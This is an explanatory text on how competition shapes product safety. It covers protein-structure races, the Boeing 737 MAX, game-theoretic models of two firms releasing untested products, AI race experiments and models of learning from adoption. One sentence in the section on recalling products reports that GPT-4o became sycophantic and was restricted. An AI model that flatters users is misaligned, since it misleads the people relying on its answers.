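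The data are 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where journals have required structural biologists to deposit their results since about 1999. Each was the first structure of its protein. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the researchers had set aside, and what proportion of the angles in the protein chain are implausible. The Data Bank calculates or checks these measures, so researchers cannot exaggerate the quality of their own work.

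Competition was harder to measure, because researchers respond to the competition they fear, which may not materialise. Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if another team had already deposited a structure of a very similar protein when the winner's became public. By this measure, 8 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in races. To capture feared competition as well, they estimated each protein's potential, meaning the citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as its type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it.

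Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Researchers working on the high-potential proteins took two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, or 11 per cent less time, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why important proteins have lower-quality structures. Allowing for the size of the protein made little difference to the results. Structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins, provide a better check. These groups care less about being first, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. As the potential of the proteins rose, the quality of these groups'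 structures fell less steeply than that of other laboratories.

Quality fell much less steeply with a protein's potential in the genomics groups than in the other laboratories. The difference implies that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by about four months, or 20 per cent. For low-potential proteins, which gave laboratories little reason to race, quality was about the same in both. Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may also have felt some competition.

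Structures that ended up in a race were finished about five months sooner than others but were almost identical in quality, which fits less neatly with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that this is because recorded races are a poor guide to the competition researchers feared. As an alternative measure of competition, they used whether a protein was human, since human proteins attract more interest for their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and this extra competition was associated with about two months' less work and 0.2 standard deviations' lower quality. The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is right only if competition is the sole reason human proteins differ in quality from others.

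Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those who read that another team was almost certainly working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, while those who read that a competing team was unlikely expected to take 17. The group told of a likely rival planned only 3.4 per cent less quality checking. Most of the other fields surveyed showed the same pattern. Because the versions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that competition makes researchers intend to work faster, though the evidence that it makes them careless is weaker.

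The researchers' haste was mild compared with that of the leader in the example from Qi's functions, who cut development time by 84 per cent. Such mild haste is roughly what one would expect when progress is hidden and losing is not a disaster. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention.

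Later researchers recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the structures of the same proteins again. They usually had to grow new crystals and start almost from the beginning, which typically cost $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if the first teams had taken more time.

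### The Boeing 737 MAX

A bad aircraft design can kill hundreds of people before anyone corrects it. Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet, in December 2010. Boeing responded the following year with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on an aircraft that American regulators had first certified in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017, and it entered service that May. Two MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

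The new engines made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The most detailed official account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records. The first of their five main themes was production pressure. They argued that the need to compete with the A320neo put Boeing under "tremendous financial pressure" and led it to cut costs and protect its schedule. The other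 themes included faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The committee's account of pilot training shows how a commercial aim could affect safety. A leading principle of the MAX programme was that pilots should not need simulator training. This made the aircraft more attractive to airlines that already flew the 737, because retraining pilots is expensive. In January 2019, three months after the first crash, Boeing was still asking the FAA to require only the lowest level of training for MCAS. It did not recommend simulator training until January 2020.

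Boeing's own employees had also warned it about the software weaknesses that later proved fatal. In December 2015, 15 months before certification, an engineer raised concerns about MCAS depending on a single sensor. In June 2016, employees raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. The committee concluded that Boeing either dismissed these concerns or did too little about them. After the crashes, Boeing decided to use two sensors and to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly. Samsung, by contrast, seems to have known nothing of its battery defect at launch.

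Certification should have worked as a pre-release test, but the FAA did not examine MCAS closely. According to the US transport department's inspector general, whom the committee cites, the FAA did not have a complete picture of the software until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's draft review then found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. Delaying the release would have helped little unless someone had used the time to examine MCAS.

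Regulators and airlines also kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. In Choi and colleagues' one-firm model, the firm withdraws its product after one accident. If Boeing had withdrawn the 737 MAX after the first crash, the second, which killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, would not have happened.

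Boeing's position does not fit the preemption model well, because it had already lost the race to be first. The A320neo entered service in January 2016, 16 months before the MAX. The follower in Qi's example would then have taken as long as a sole seller. Boeing could not wait that long, because airlines order aircraft years ahead and keep them for decades, so every month without a competitive product risked losing customers to Airbus for a long time. The pressure on Boeing came more from the high cost of waiting, discussed in the previous section, than from a race to be first.

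Boeing's problems probably had other sources besides competition with Airbus. Many of the observers and employees the committee cites blame a change in culture after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came to Boeing with the merger, said in 2004 that he had meant to make it run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". That was six years before Airbus launched the A320neo. Even without a rival, Boeing would have had some reason to avoid simulator training, since airlines would pay more for an aircraft that was cheap to introduce.

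The records make it credible that competition shaped the schedule and cost targets under which Boeing's managers dismissed warnings, but we cannot tell from them how the same managers would have behaved without Airbus. Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of competition because the genomics groups did similar work with less reason to race. There was no similar manufacturer with less reason to race to compare with Boeing.

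## Two firms, an uncertain hazard and a test

In the preemption models, everyone knows how good a product is when it comes out. In Choi and colleagues' model, two competing firms instead face the same problem as the sole seller discussed earlier. Neither firm knows whether its product is safe, and each can release it immediately or test it first. A lead over the rival is then valuable only if the leader's product turns out to be safe.

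### How the model works

The two firms are identical and choose at the same time, so neither knows what the other has decided. The risk λ, the accident cost L and the weight δ on the second period mean the same as in the one-firm model. A safe product that serves the whole market again earns 1 per period.

The two products may well be unsafe for the same reason. AI developers, for example, use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model could easily appear in another's. Choi and colleagues describe this correlated risk with a number, ρ. At ρ = 0, the safety of one product has nothing to do with the safety of the other. At ρ = 1, the products are always safe together or unsafe together. The chance that both are safe is:

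Pr(both safe) = (1−λ)² + ρλ(1−λ)

With λ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.5, both products are safe with probability 0.326, both are unsafe with probability 0.426, and only one is safe with probability 0.248.

If both firms release at once, each gets half of the customers, so it earns ½ if its product is safe and pays L/2 if it is not. A firm whose product causes an accident withdraws it. If the rival's product is safe, the rival is then the only seller in the second period.

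If only one firm releases its product in the first period, it has the whole market for that period and bears all of L if the product is unsafe. If the product is safe and the other firm joins in the second period, the early firm keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market and the latecomer gets 1−k. Everyone can see whether a released product was safe, but a firm's test results stay private.

### Two incentives to release early

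A firm deciding whether to release early has to consider what its rival will do. If the rival is going to wait, releasing early puts the firm ahead, and Choi and colleagues call this gain the preemption incentive. If the rival is going to release early, doing the same only keeps the firm from falling behind, and they call this gain the fear of missing out. The term refers here to a difference between two payoffs rather than an emotion.

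Both incentives are easiest to work out when the test is perfect. In that case, a firm that waits learns everything about its product that it would have learned by releasing it, so the only reason to release early is the effect on market share.

Going early has a cost, because the firm sells an untested product for one period. For a firm that serves the whole market, the average result of that period is:

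E = (1−λ) − λL

With λ = 0.55 and L = 1, E is −0.10, the same loss as for the sole seller. The loss is half as large if the rival releases too, because the firms share the customers and the accidents.

The gain from going early comes in the second period, and only if both products are safe. If just one is safe, its maker gets the whole market in the second period whether or not it went first. If both are safe, a firm that goes ahead of a waiting rival raises its share from ½ to k. A firm that releases alongside its rival, instead of letting the rival go ahead, raises its share from 1−k to ½. The improvement is k−½ either way, so the expected gain is the same in both situations:

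G = δ × Pr(both safe) × (k−½)

Putting the gain and the cost together gives the two incentives:

preemption incentive = G − |E|

fear of missing out = G − |E|/2

If G is greater than |E|, each firm does better to release early whatever the other does. If G is less than |E|/2, each does better to wait whatever the other does. Between these limits, each firm wants to do the same as its rival, so they may both release or both wait. The worked example produces all three results as the early firm's share rises, with δ = 1:

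| Share kept by a lone early firm (k) | Gain from being first (G) | Preemption incentive | Fear of missing out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.033 | −0.067 | −0.017 | Both wait |
| 0.7 | 0.065 | −0.035 | 0.015 | Both wait or both release |
| 0.9 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.081 | Both release |

At k = 0.9, a firm's own payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.287 | 0.156 |
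| Firm releases | 0.317 | 0.237 |

The figure of 0.317 for a lone releaser, for example, is its average payoff over three cases, weighted by their probabilities. With probability 0.326 both products are safe, and the firm earns 1 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. With probability 0.124 only its own product is safe, and it earns 2. With probability 0.55 its product is unsafe, and it pays 1.

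Releasing is better in both columns, so both firms release and get 0.237 each, although waiting would have given them 0.287 each. Joint profit falls from 0.574 to 0.474, and by that standard this is a race to the bottom. The difference equals |E|, the expected loss from one period of untested sales. First-mover advantage adds nothing to joint profit, because one firm gains only what the other loses. A sole seller with a perfect test would also wait in this example. Harm to outsiders is in addition to the firms' own loss.

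### When either outcome is possible

At k = 0.7, both firms will wait if each expects the other to wait, and both will release if each expects the other to release. Both are better off if they wait, but a firm that is unsure of its rival has to weigh the chance that the rival will release while it waits.

Suppose it thinks the rival will release with probability p. Its expected gain from releasing is then G − |E| + p|E|/2, which is positive when:

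p > 2(1 − G/|E|)

At k = 0.7, the firm should release only if it thinks the rival is at least 70 per cent likely to do so. This threshold falls to 37 per cent at k = 0.75 and to 4 per cent at k = 0.8. Firms with a strong first-mover advantage could therefore release early because each has a very slight doubt that the other will wait, even though both would be content to wait.

When Choi and colleagues map where races occur, they mostly assume that firms settle on the better outcome. They say this keeps the exposition short, and that including races driven by fear of missing out makes races possible under a much wider range of conditions, even when the two products' risks are unrelated. In this example, their assumption seems reasonable for k = 0.7 but is hard to defend for k = 0.8.

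Trust plays a similar role in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms keep developing a technology that could end both their profits, and each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. In the version where stopping together would be best from the outset, neither firm ever stops if trust is low. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race for ever. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race for ever becomes very small.

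Fudenberg and Koh also recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are consistent with both k = 0.7 and k = 0.9, since in either case both firms would rather that everyone waited. At k = 0.7 a firm will wait if it is confident that its rival will, but at k = 0.9 it would release even if it were certain of that. Amodei's concern about enforcement therefore makes more sense at k = 0.9.

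Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose "Safe" development, which moved the company forward one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

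Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the two were level and the player's own last choice had been Safe, the opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of the player choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. However, these results came from exploratory analysis after both hypotheses registered in advance had failed. Players did not behave differently at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

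It is also unclear why the players copied each other. An Unsafe choice paid 1.4 more per round than a Safe one whatever the opponent did, so the payments within a round gave them no reason to copy. They may have worried about losing the prize, as the theory suggests, or they may have been retaliating.

### Why similar products encourage a race

When the test is perfect, both firms are keener to release early if their products have the same weaknesses, though one might expect this similarity to make them more careful.

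This is because a lead matters only if the rival's product is also safe. If the risks are unrelated, a firm with a safe product has a 45 per cent chance of facing a rival with a safe product in the second period. That chance rises to about 73 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 100 per cent at ρ = 1. A firm cares more about getting the larger share of the market when it is more likely to have to split it.

In the worked example, a fairly small similarity between the firms' risks is enough to change the result. At k = 0.9, the firms may either race or wait when their risks are unrelated, but they race once ρ passes about 0.19. At k = 0.7, they wait when the risks are unrelated, but fear of missing out can make both release once ρ passes the same value.

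With an imperfect test, similarity still strengthens the preemption incentive, but its effect on fear of missing out depends on how much a firm can learn from its rival's release. Similarity makes a firm more eager to join an early release if the firm would trust its own clean test even after the rival had an accident, and more willing to hold back and watch if the accident would change its mind.

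AI models seem to share weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

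More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. In the 71-model comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5 or 6 percentage points more agreement, while having the same developer went with only about 2 points more. If that pattern extends to safety, competition between the best AI companies may provide less variety than you would expect from the number of companies. But a shared wrong answer in an exam is very different from a shared tendency to cause accidents. The study makes it plausible that ρ is above zero for AI, but it doesn't show how large ρ is.

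### Why a better test may not prevent a race

A more accurate test makes waiting more attractive. Choi and colleagues prove that both the preemption incentive and the fear of missing out weaken as the test improves, at least when L and δ are 1. Yet a better test can turn an early release that served both firms well into a race to the bottom. The following figures use k = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5:

| Chance that the test catches an unsafe product (β) | Each firm's payoff if both wait | If both release | A lone releaser's payoff | Result |
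|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.209 | 0.237 | 0.247 | Both release, which maximises joint profit |
| 0.92 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.249 | Both release, although waiting would earn more |
| 0.95 | 0.260 | 0.237 | 0.250 | Both wait or both release |
| 1.00 | 0.287 | 0.237 | 0.252 | Both wait or both release |

When the test catches 85 per cent of unsafe products, the firms release, and this gives them a higher joint profit than testing would. Release shows for certain which products are safe, and if only one is, its maker can serve the whole market. The information from release is therefore more valuable to a pair of firms than to a sole seller, who would already prefer to test at this level of accuracy.

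When the test catches 92 per cent, the two firms would do better together if both waited, but each would still gain by going ahead of a rival that waited. Both therefore go ahead, as they did with the worse test, and lose the benefit of the better one. In this example, the race is unavoidable when the test catches between about 91 and 93 per cent. Above that, the firms can avoid it if they trust each other enough.

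With a stronger first-mover advantage, even a perfect test may not stop the firms from racing, because neither can spare the time to run it. At k = 0.9 they race at every accuracy above about 91 per cent, and their loss grows as the test improves, from 0.007 each at 92 per cent to 0.050 each at 100 per cent.

### What happens as the risk rises

A higher risk discourages early release in two ways. It makes untested sales more costly, and it lowers the chance that both products will be safe, which is the only case in which a lead has value under a perfect test. Choi and colleagues find that as λ rises, the danger of a race gives way to the danger of too little early release, and eventually both disappear. With L = δ = 1 and k = 0.7, the ranges are:

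| Risk that a product is unsafe (λ) | What the firms do, compared with what maximises their joint profit |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Both release early, which is best for them |
| 0.50 to 0.58 | They may race |
| 0.58 to 0.73 | They may release too little early |
| Above 0.73 | Neither releases early, which is best for them |

"May" is needed because the result within each of the two middle ranges also depends on how accurate the test is and how similar the products are. The table also assumes that firms settle on the better outcome when two are possible. If they don't, fear of missing out can still cause a race at risks between 0.58 and 0.73. Too little early release occurs there mainly because each firm wants the other to try its product on the public first.

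A stronger first-mover advantage extends the range in which a race is possible. At k = 0.9 the range reaches 0.64 instead of 0.58. The upper limit of 0.73, beyond which nobody releases early, does not depend on k.

Firms can race even when their products are more likely to be safe than dangerous. The high figures result from setting L at one period's profit. If an accident instead costs nine times as much, the test is perfect, k = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the firms race at risks between 10 and 13 per cent, and may do so up to about 16 per cent. Below 10 per cent they still release early, possibly much too early for society, but this no longer counts as a race to the bottom because each expects to profit from untested sales.

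### How much the results depend on the assumptions

With a perfect test, fear of missing out is stronger than the preemption incentive only because two early firms share the loss from accidents. That assumption is reasonable for phone batteries, since half as many phones should mean about half as many fires, but less so for a product that could cause a disaster however few people use it. If each firm bore the whole of L even with half of the market, a firm that joined its rival's early release at k = 0.9 would get −0.038, compared with 0.156 for waiting, so only one firm would release early. A race in which each firm releases early because the other has decided to is therefore more plausible for products that cause ordinary accidents than for those with which a single user could set off a catastrophe.

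Real competitors also differ in how much an accident would cost them. Suppose that it costs one firm 1 and the other 1.2, again with a perfect test and k = 0.9. The more exposed firm would wait if its rival waited, since its expected loss from untested sales is 0.21 and its gain from being first is only 0.131. But its rival will release whatever it does, and its expected loss from releasing too is only 0.105, so it also releases. If an accident cost it 2, it would wait even though its rival released.

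Polborn (2025) finds something similar in a contest where the competitors value the prize differently. They all take the same level of risk, and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. A difference in ability may have the opposite effect. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* studies competitors who may or may not know each other's capabilities. Those who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners on safety to win.

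Choi and colleagues also checked what happens if competition lowers prices, which their main model rules out. They let a second firm's presence slightly reduce profit per customer and examined moderate first-mover advantages. Each firm then has less reason to release early, but joint profit from an early release falls even faster because the firms compete in both periods instead of one. Unavoidable races therefore occur under a wider range of test accuracies and similarities than in the main model. The effect on races driven by fear of missing out is mixed.

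This supports the main result only when price competition is mild. In the example with a perfect test and k = 0.9, a 25% drop in profit per customer would end the race, because a lead would no longer be worth the expected loss from untested sales.

The assumption that every unsafe product is exposed as unsafe within one period also has a large effect. If an unsafe product instead sold normally in the first period and caused its accident only in the second, an early firm with the market to itself would earn 1 for certain and then face a 55 per cent chance of losing 1. Its average gain would be 0.45, so it would release even with no first-mover advantage. Hazards that take years to appear could therefore encourage early release more than the model suggests, especially if managers expect to have left by then.

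The three-part pattern does not depend on having only two release dates. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop a technology, and a disaster becomes possible when they get ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. In a middle range both can be equilibria, and when the danger is high only restraint can. However, the disaster would end both firms' profits, which gives them a reason for caution that is missing from Choi and colleagues' model.

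Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the firms in their model cannot spend money to make a product safer. Competition can change when the firms release but not the value of λ. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives. In a large enough market, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

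In Polborn's earlier contest, by contrast, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The two models therefore differ on whether more competitors make a race safer, and Choi and colleagues' results cover only two firms, so they cannot resolve the difference. But if firms under pressure cut their safety spending, a race would lead them to release products that are more dangerous as well as less tested.

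## Learning about safety from products already in use

A firm that holds its product back can test it and watch what happens to a rival's customers. If the two products are similar, an accident with the rival's product is bad news about the firm's own, and a trouble-free launch is good news. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model sometimes wait too long for their own joint profit because the firm that waits gets this information free while its rival pays for any accident.

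Suppose that a product is unsafe with probability 0.6, and that a test catches 75 per cent of unsafe products. A clean test alone lowers the risk to 27 per cent. If the rival's product is moderately similar (ρ = 0.5) and has turned out to be safe, the risk falls to 10 per cent. If the rival has had an accident, the risk is 50 per cent despite the clean test. At that level of risk, a firm only breaks even when an accident costs one period's profit, and it would drop its product if the two products were any more alike.

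Drug companies seem to learn from each other in this way. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites a study by Krieger (2021), which found that companies became more likely to abandon a drug project after a rival gave up on one based on similar technology, even though they then had less reason to fear being beaten to the market.

### When nobody wants to go first

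The incentive to watch is strongest when the two products are certain to be safe or unsafe together (ρ = 1), because one release then settles the question for both firms. Keep the risk at 0.6 and the test at 75 per cent. Let an accident cost one period's profit, let both periods count equally, and let a firm that releases alone keep 60 per cent of the market. Each firm's own payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
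|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.069 | 0.16 |
| Firm releases | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If only one firm releases its product, it has a 40 per cent chance of earning 1 in the first period and 0.6 in the second, and a 60 per cent chance of losing 1, for an average of 0.04. The firm that waits enters only if its rival's product proves safe, so it never has an accident. It earns 0.4 if it enters, for an average of 0.16.

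Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases first. Together they earn 0.14, but they would earn 0.20 if either one or both released, since a second release would reveal nothing new. A firm that released alone, however, would earn a quarter of what the other earned by watching.

This happens only within a fairly narrow range of risk. With the same test and market shares, both firms release when the risk is below about 0.55. Between 0.55 and 0.58, one releases and the other watches, which does not reduce their joint profit. Between 0.58 and 0.64, neither releases, although a release would raise their joint profit. Above 0.64, they are right to wait.

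A stronger first-mover advantage can solve the problem, because it rewards the firm that takes the risk. At a risk of 0.6, one firm will release first if it would keep more than about 67 per cent of the market, and both will release if a lone releaser would keep more than 75 per cent. The advantage that causes a race in other conditions can therefore also lead a firm to run a useful experiment.

An experiment that benefits the firms can still harm society. Suppose a safe product yields a total benefit of 2 per period, including the firm's profit, and an accident does total damage of 3, of which the firms pay 1. Early release is then worth −0.20 to society and waiting is worth 0.01, so society is better off if the firms wait, even though they release too little for their own good. Early release would be better for society only if the total damage were below about 2.4.

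If two products' risks are unrelated, a firm can learn nothing about its own product from its rival's experience. Choi and colleagues point out that the firm may still let the rival release first if the first-mover advantage is small, because the rival may have an accident and withdraw, leaving the firm the whole market.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

Later makers of a medical device also benefit from the pioneer's experience, mainly because the regulator learns from it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied how long new devices spend in the US approval process. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer there than the next one, which implies about 28 months against 21. Earlier research had found that pioneers in drugs had an advantage with the regulator.

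Stern found that technological novelty did little to explain why the first device takes longer to approve. Uncertainty about procedure seems to have mattered more, since the pioneer has to apply before it is clear what the regulator will want to see. In an earlier version of the study, which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, later entrants' approval times fell by about 40 per cent once there was formal guidance on what an application should contain.

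Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. The delay also uses up 16 to 21 per cent of the time the pioneer could expect to have without competitors, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the new kinds. The delay may discourage small companies from going first, though other differences between small and large companies could also explain the gap.

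Stern has noted that the result applies to devices that gained approval and stayed on the market, so it leaves out the pioneers that failed. It also concerns review time, not patient safety. Followers gain from a pioneer's efforts, but we cannot tell from these figures whether any company held a device back to see how a pioneer fared.

### Is release the only way to learn?

A stronger version of OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment holds that early release is the only way to find out what is wrong. It has four premises:

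1. Some serious hazards appear only in real use, however carefully the firm tests the product.
2. The more people use the product, the sooner those hazards come to light.
3. They come to light soon enough for someone to respond.
4. The response stops the harm.

If all four are true, holding a product back only postpones the discovery. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) offers a model for examining them. A regulator chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, AI also does damage d, which is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the proportion of society that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

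Suppose b = 1 and d = 3, and both periods count equally. If society cannot learn from adoption, adopting is worthwhile only if μ is below one third. If society can learn and reverse its decision, full adoption is worth 1 − 3μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, because society continues only if AI has proved harmless. The total is positive if μ is below one half. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may therefore still want everyone to adopt it, to find out whether it is harmful.

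The result changes if adoption is irreversible. When a proportion x of society adopts AI in the first period, what it learns is then worth:

value of learning = μ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

This is zero when x is 0, because nobody has found anything out. It is also zero when x is 1, because everyone has already adopted AI and cannot go back. Learning is most valuable when half of society has adopted it and the other half can still avoid the harm. The best level of adoption in the first period is:

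| Probability that AI is harmful (μ) | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.30 | Full | Full | 58% |
| 0.36 | None | Full | 44% |
| 0.45 | None | Full | None |
| 0.60 | None | None | None |

These figures come directly from the payoffs in the model because the 2024 manuscript has some algebra slips in its formulas for the best level of adoption.

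*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a much more cautious conclusion. In its model, sectors of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, however few sectors use the technology.

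In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when the technology adds more to growth because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

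Waiting appears to sacrifice little in their example because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. By their formula, the first sector should adopt it after about 18 years at the slower growth rate and about 9 years at the faster one. If the technology were already much better, society would have a reason to start adopting it sooner.

### Wide use, limited use or time

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman chose theirs for simplicity, and argue that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, or might itself increase the risk. Gans calls their kind of learning "lab learning" and thinks it works best when a product behaves in the laboratory much as it will in the world, and less well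 when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, might seem harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it.

The first premise is therefore true of some hazards and false of others. Tests before release can provide some information. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in the European Union and the United States and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements.

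The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a small release may reveal almost as much as a large one. Samsung received about one report of overheating for every 20,000 Galaxy Note 7 phones in America. At that rate, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one report if it had sold only 60,000. One report might not have been enough to identify the fault, but Samsung could have had a warning without selling nearly two million phones.

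In Gans's model, at μ = 0.45, full adoption is worth 0.20 if society can reverse it. If adoption by 10 per cent of society were enough to reveal any harm for certain, limiting adoption to that 10 per cent would be worth 0.515, because far fewer people would be exposed while society found out whether the product was harmful. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments that can identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. The value of learning from use therefore does not necessarily justify releasing a product to everybody.

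A year of use without a disaster is evidence only against hazards that would have appeared within a year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, one year without a disaster lowers the chance that there will ever be one from 20 per cent to 19.2 per cent. After 20 such years, the chance is still about 8 per cent. In a few months of use, both the firm that released the technology and a rival watching it would learn almost nothing about a hazard of this kind.

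### Whether a firm can take its product back

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the kind of product. A company that offers an AI model as an online service keeps the model on its own computers, so if it finds a fault, it can restrict or replace the model for every user at once, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. These companies can remove the file from their websites, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

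Once the weights are published, the company also can no longer see how people use the model, so it may hear about misuse late or never. Independent researchers can examine the weights closely and may find faults that the company missed, but possibly too late for the company to do more than warn people. In the table above, a 45 per cent chance of harm justifies full adoption if it is reversible and no adoption if it is not. For a dangerous model, the case for learning from release is therefore much stronger for a service than for downloadable weights.

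Withdrawing a service does not undo all its effects either. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even if the models prove to harm students' learning. Users may also have no better product to switch to. Gans worries that by the time a harm appears, developers may have put so much work into one design that changing to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He recommends funding research on alternatives beforehand. This would also make rival products less alike, so a fault in one would be less likely to affect them all.

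### What rivals learn from test results

Firms could avoid some dangerous experiments on the public by sharing their test results. In the earlier example, where the two products are always safe or unsafe together, two firms that wait earn only 0.069 each because they keep their results private. If the products are unsafe, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one firm's test misses the fault and that firm releases its product. If the firms shared their results, this chance would fall to 6 per cent, because an unsafe product would reach the market only if both tests missed the fault. Each firm would then earn 0.181 by waiting, more than the 0.10 it would get if both released immediately.

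That calculation assumes the tests miss faults independently. Firms that use similar tests on similar products may well miss the same faults, which would make sharing results less useful. Firms also have a reason to lie, since falsely reporting a failure might scare a rival out of the market, so each firm would need to be able to check the other's results.

Sharing failed test results can also make firms hurry. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, several firms consider launching the same kind of project, which is either good or bad for all of them. Each firm runs its own tests for as long as it likes, and a failed test proves that the project is bad. Only the first to launch earns anything. When failures are secret, a firm that sees no rival launching is more cautious, because a rival may have found a fault and quietly given up. Publishing failures removes that worry, so firms launch sooner.

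Suppose that half of all projects are bad, and that launching costs 70 per cent of what a good project earns. Competing firms launch as soon as they think a project has a 70 per cent chance of being good, because waiting longer risks losing the market. Requiring firms to publish their failures helps them reach that threshold faster but does not change it. With two firms, the earliest launch comes in half the time, and they still launch about 43 per cent of the bad projects. If a launch at that point does society more harm than good on average, the requirement only makes the harm happen sooner.

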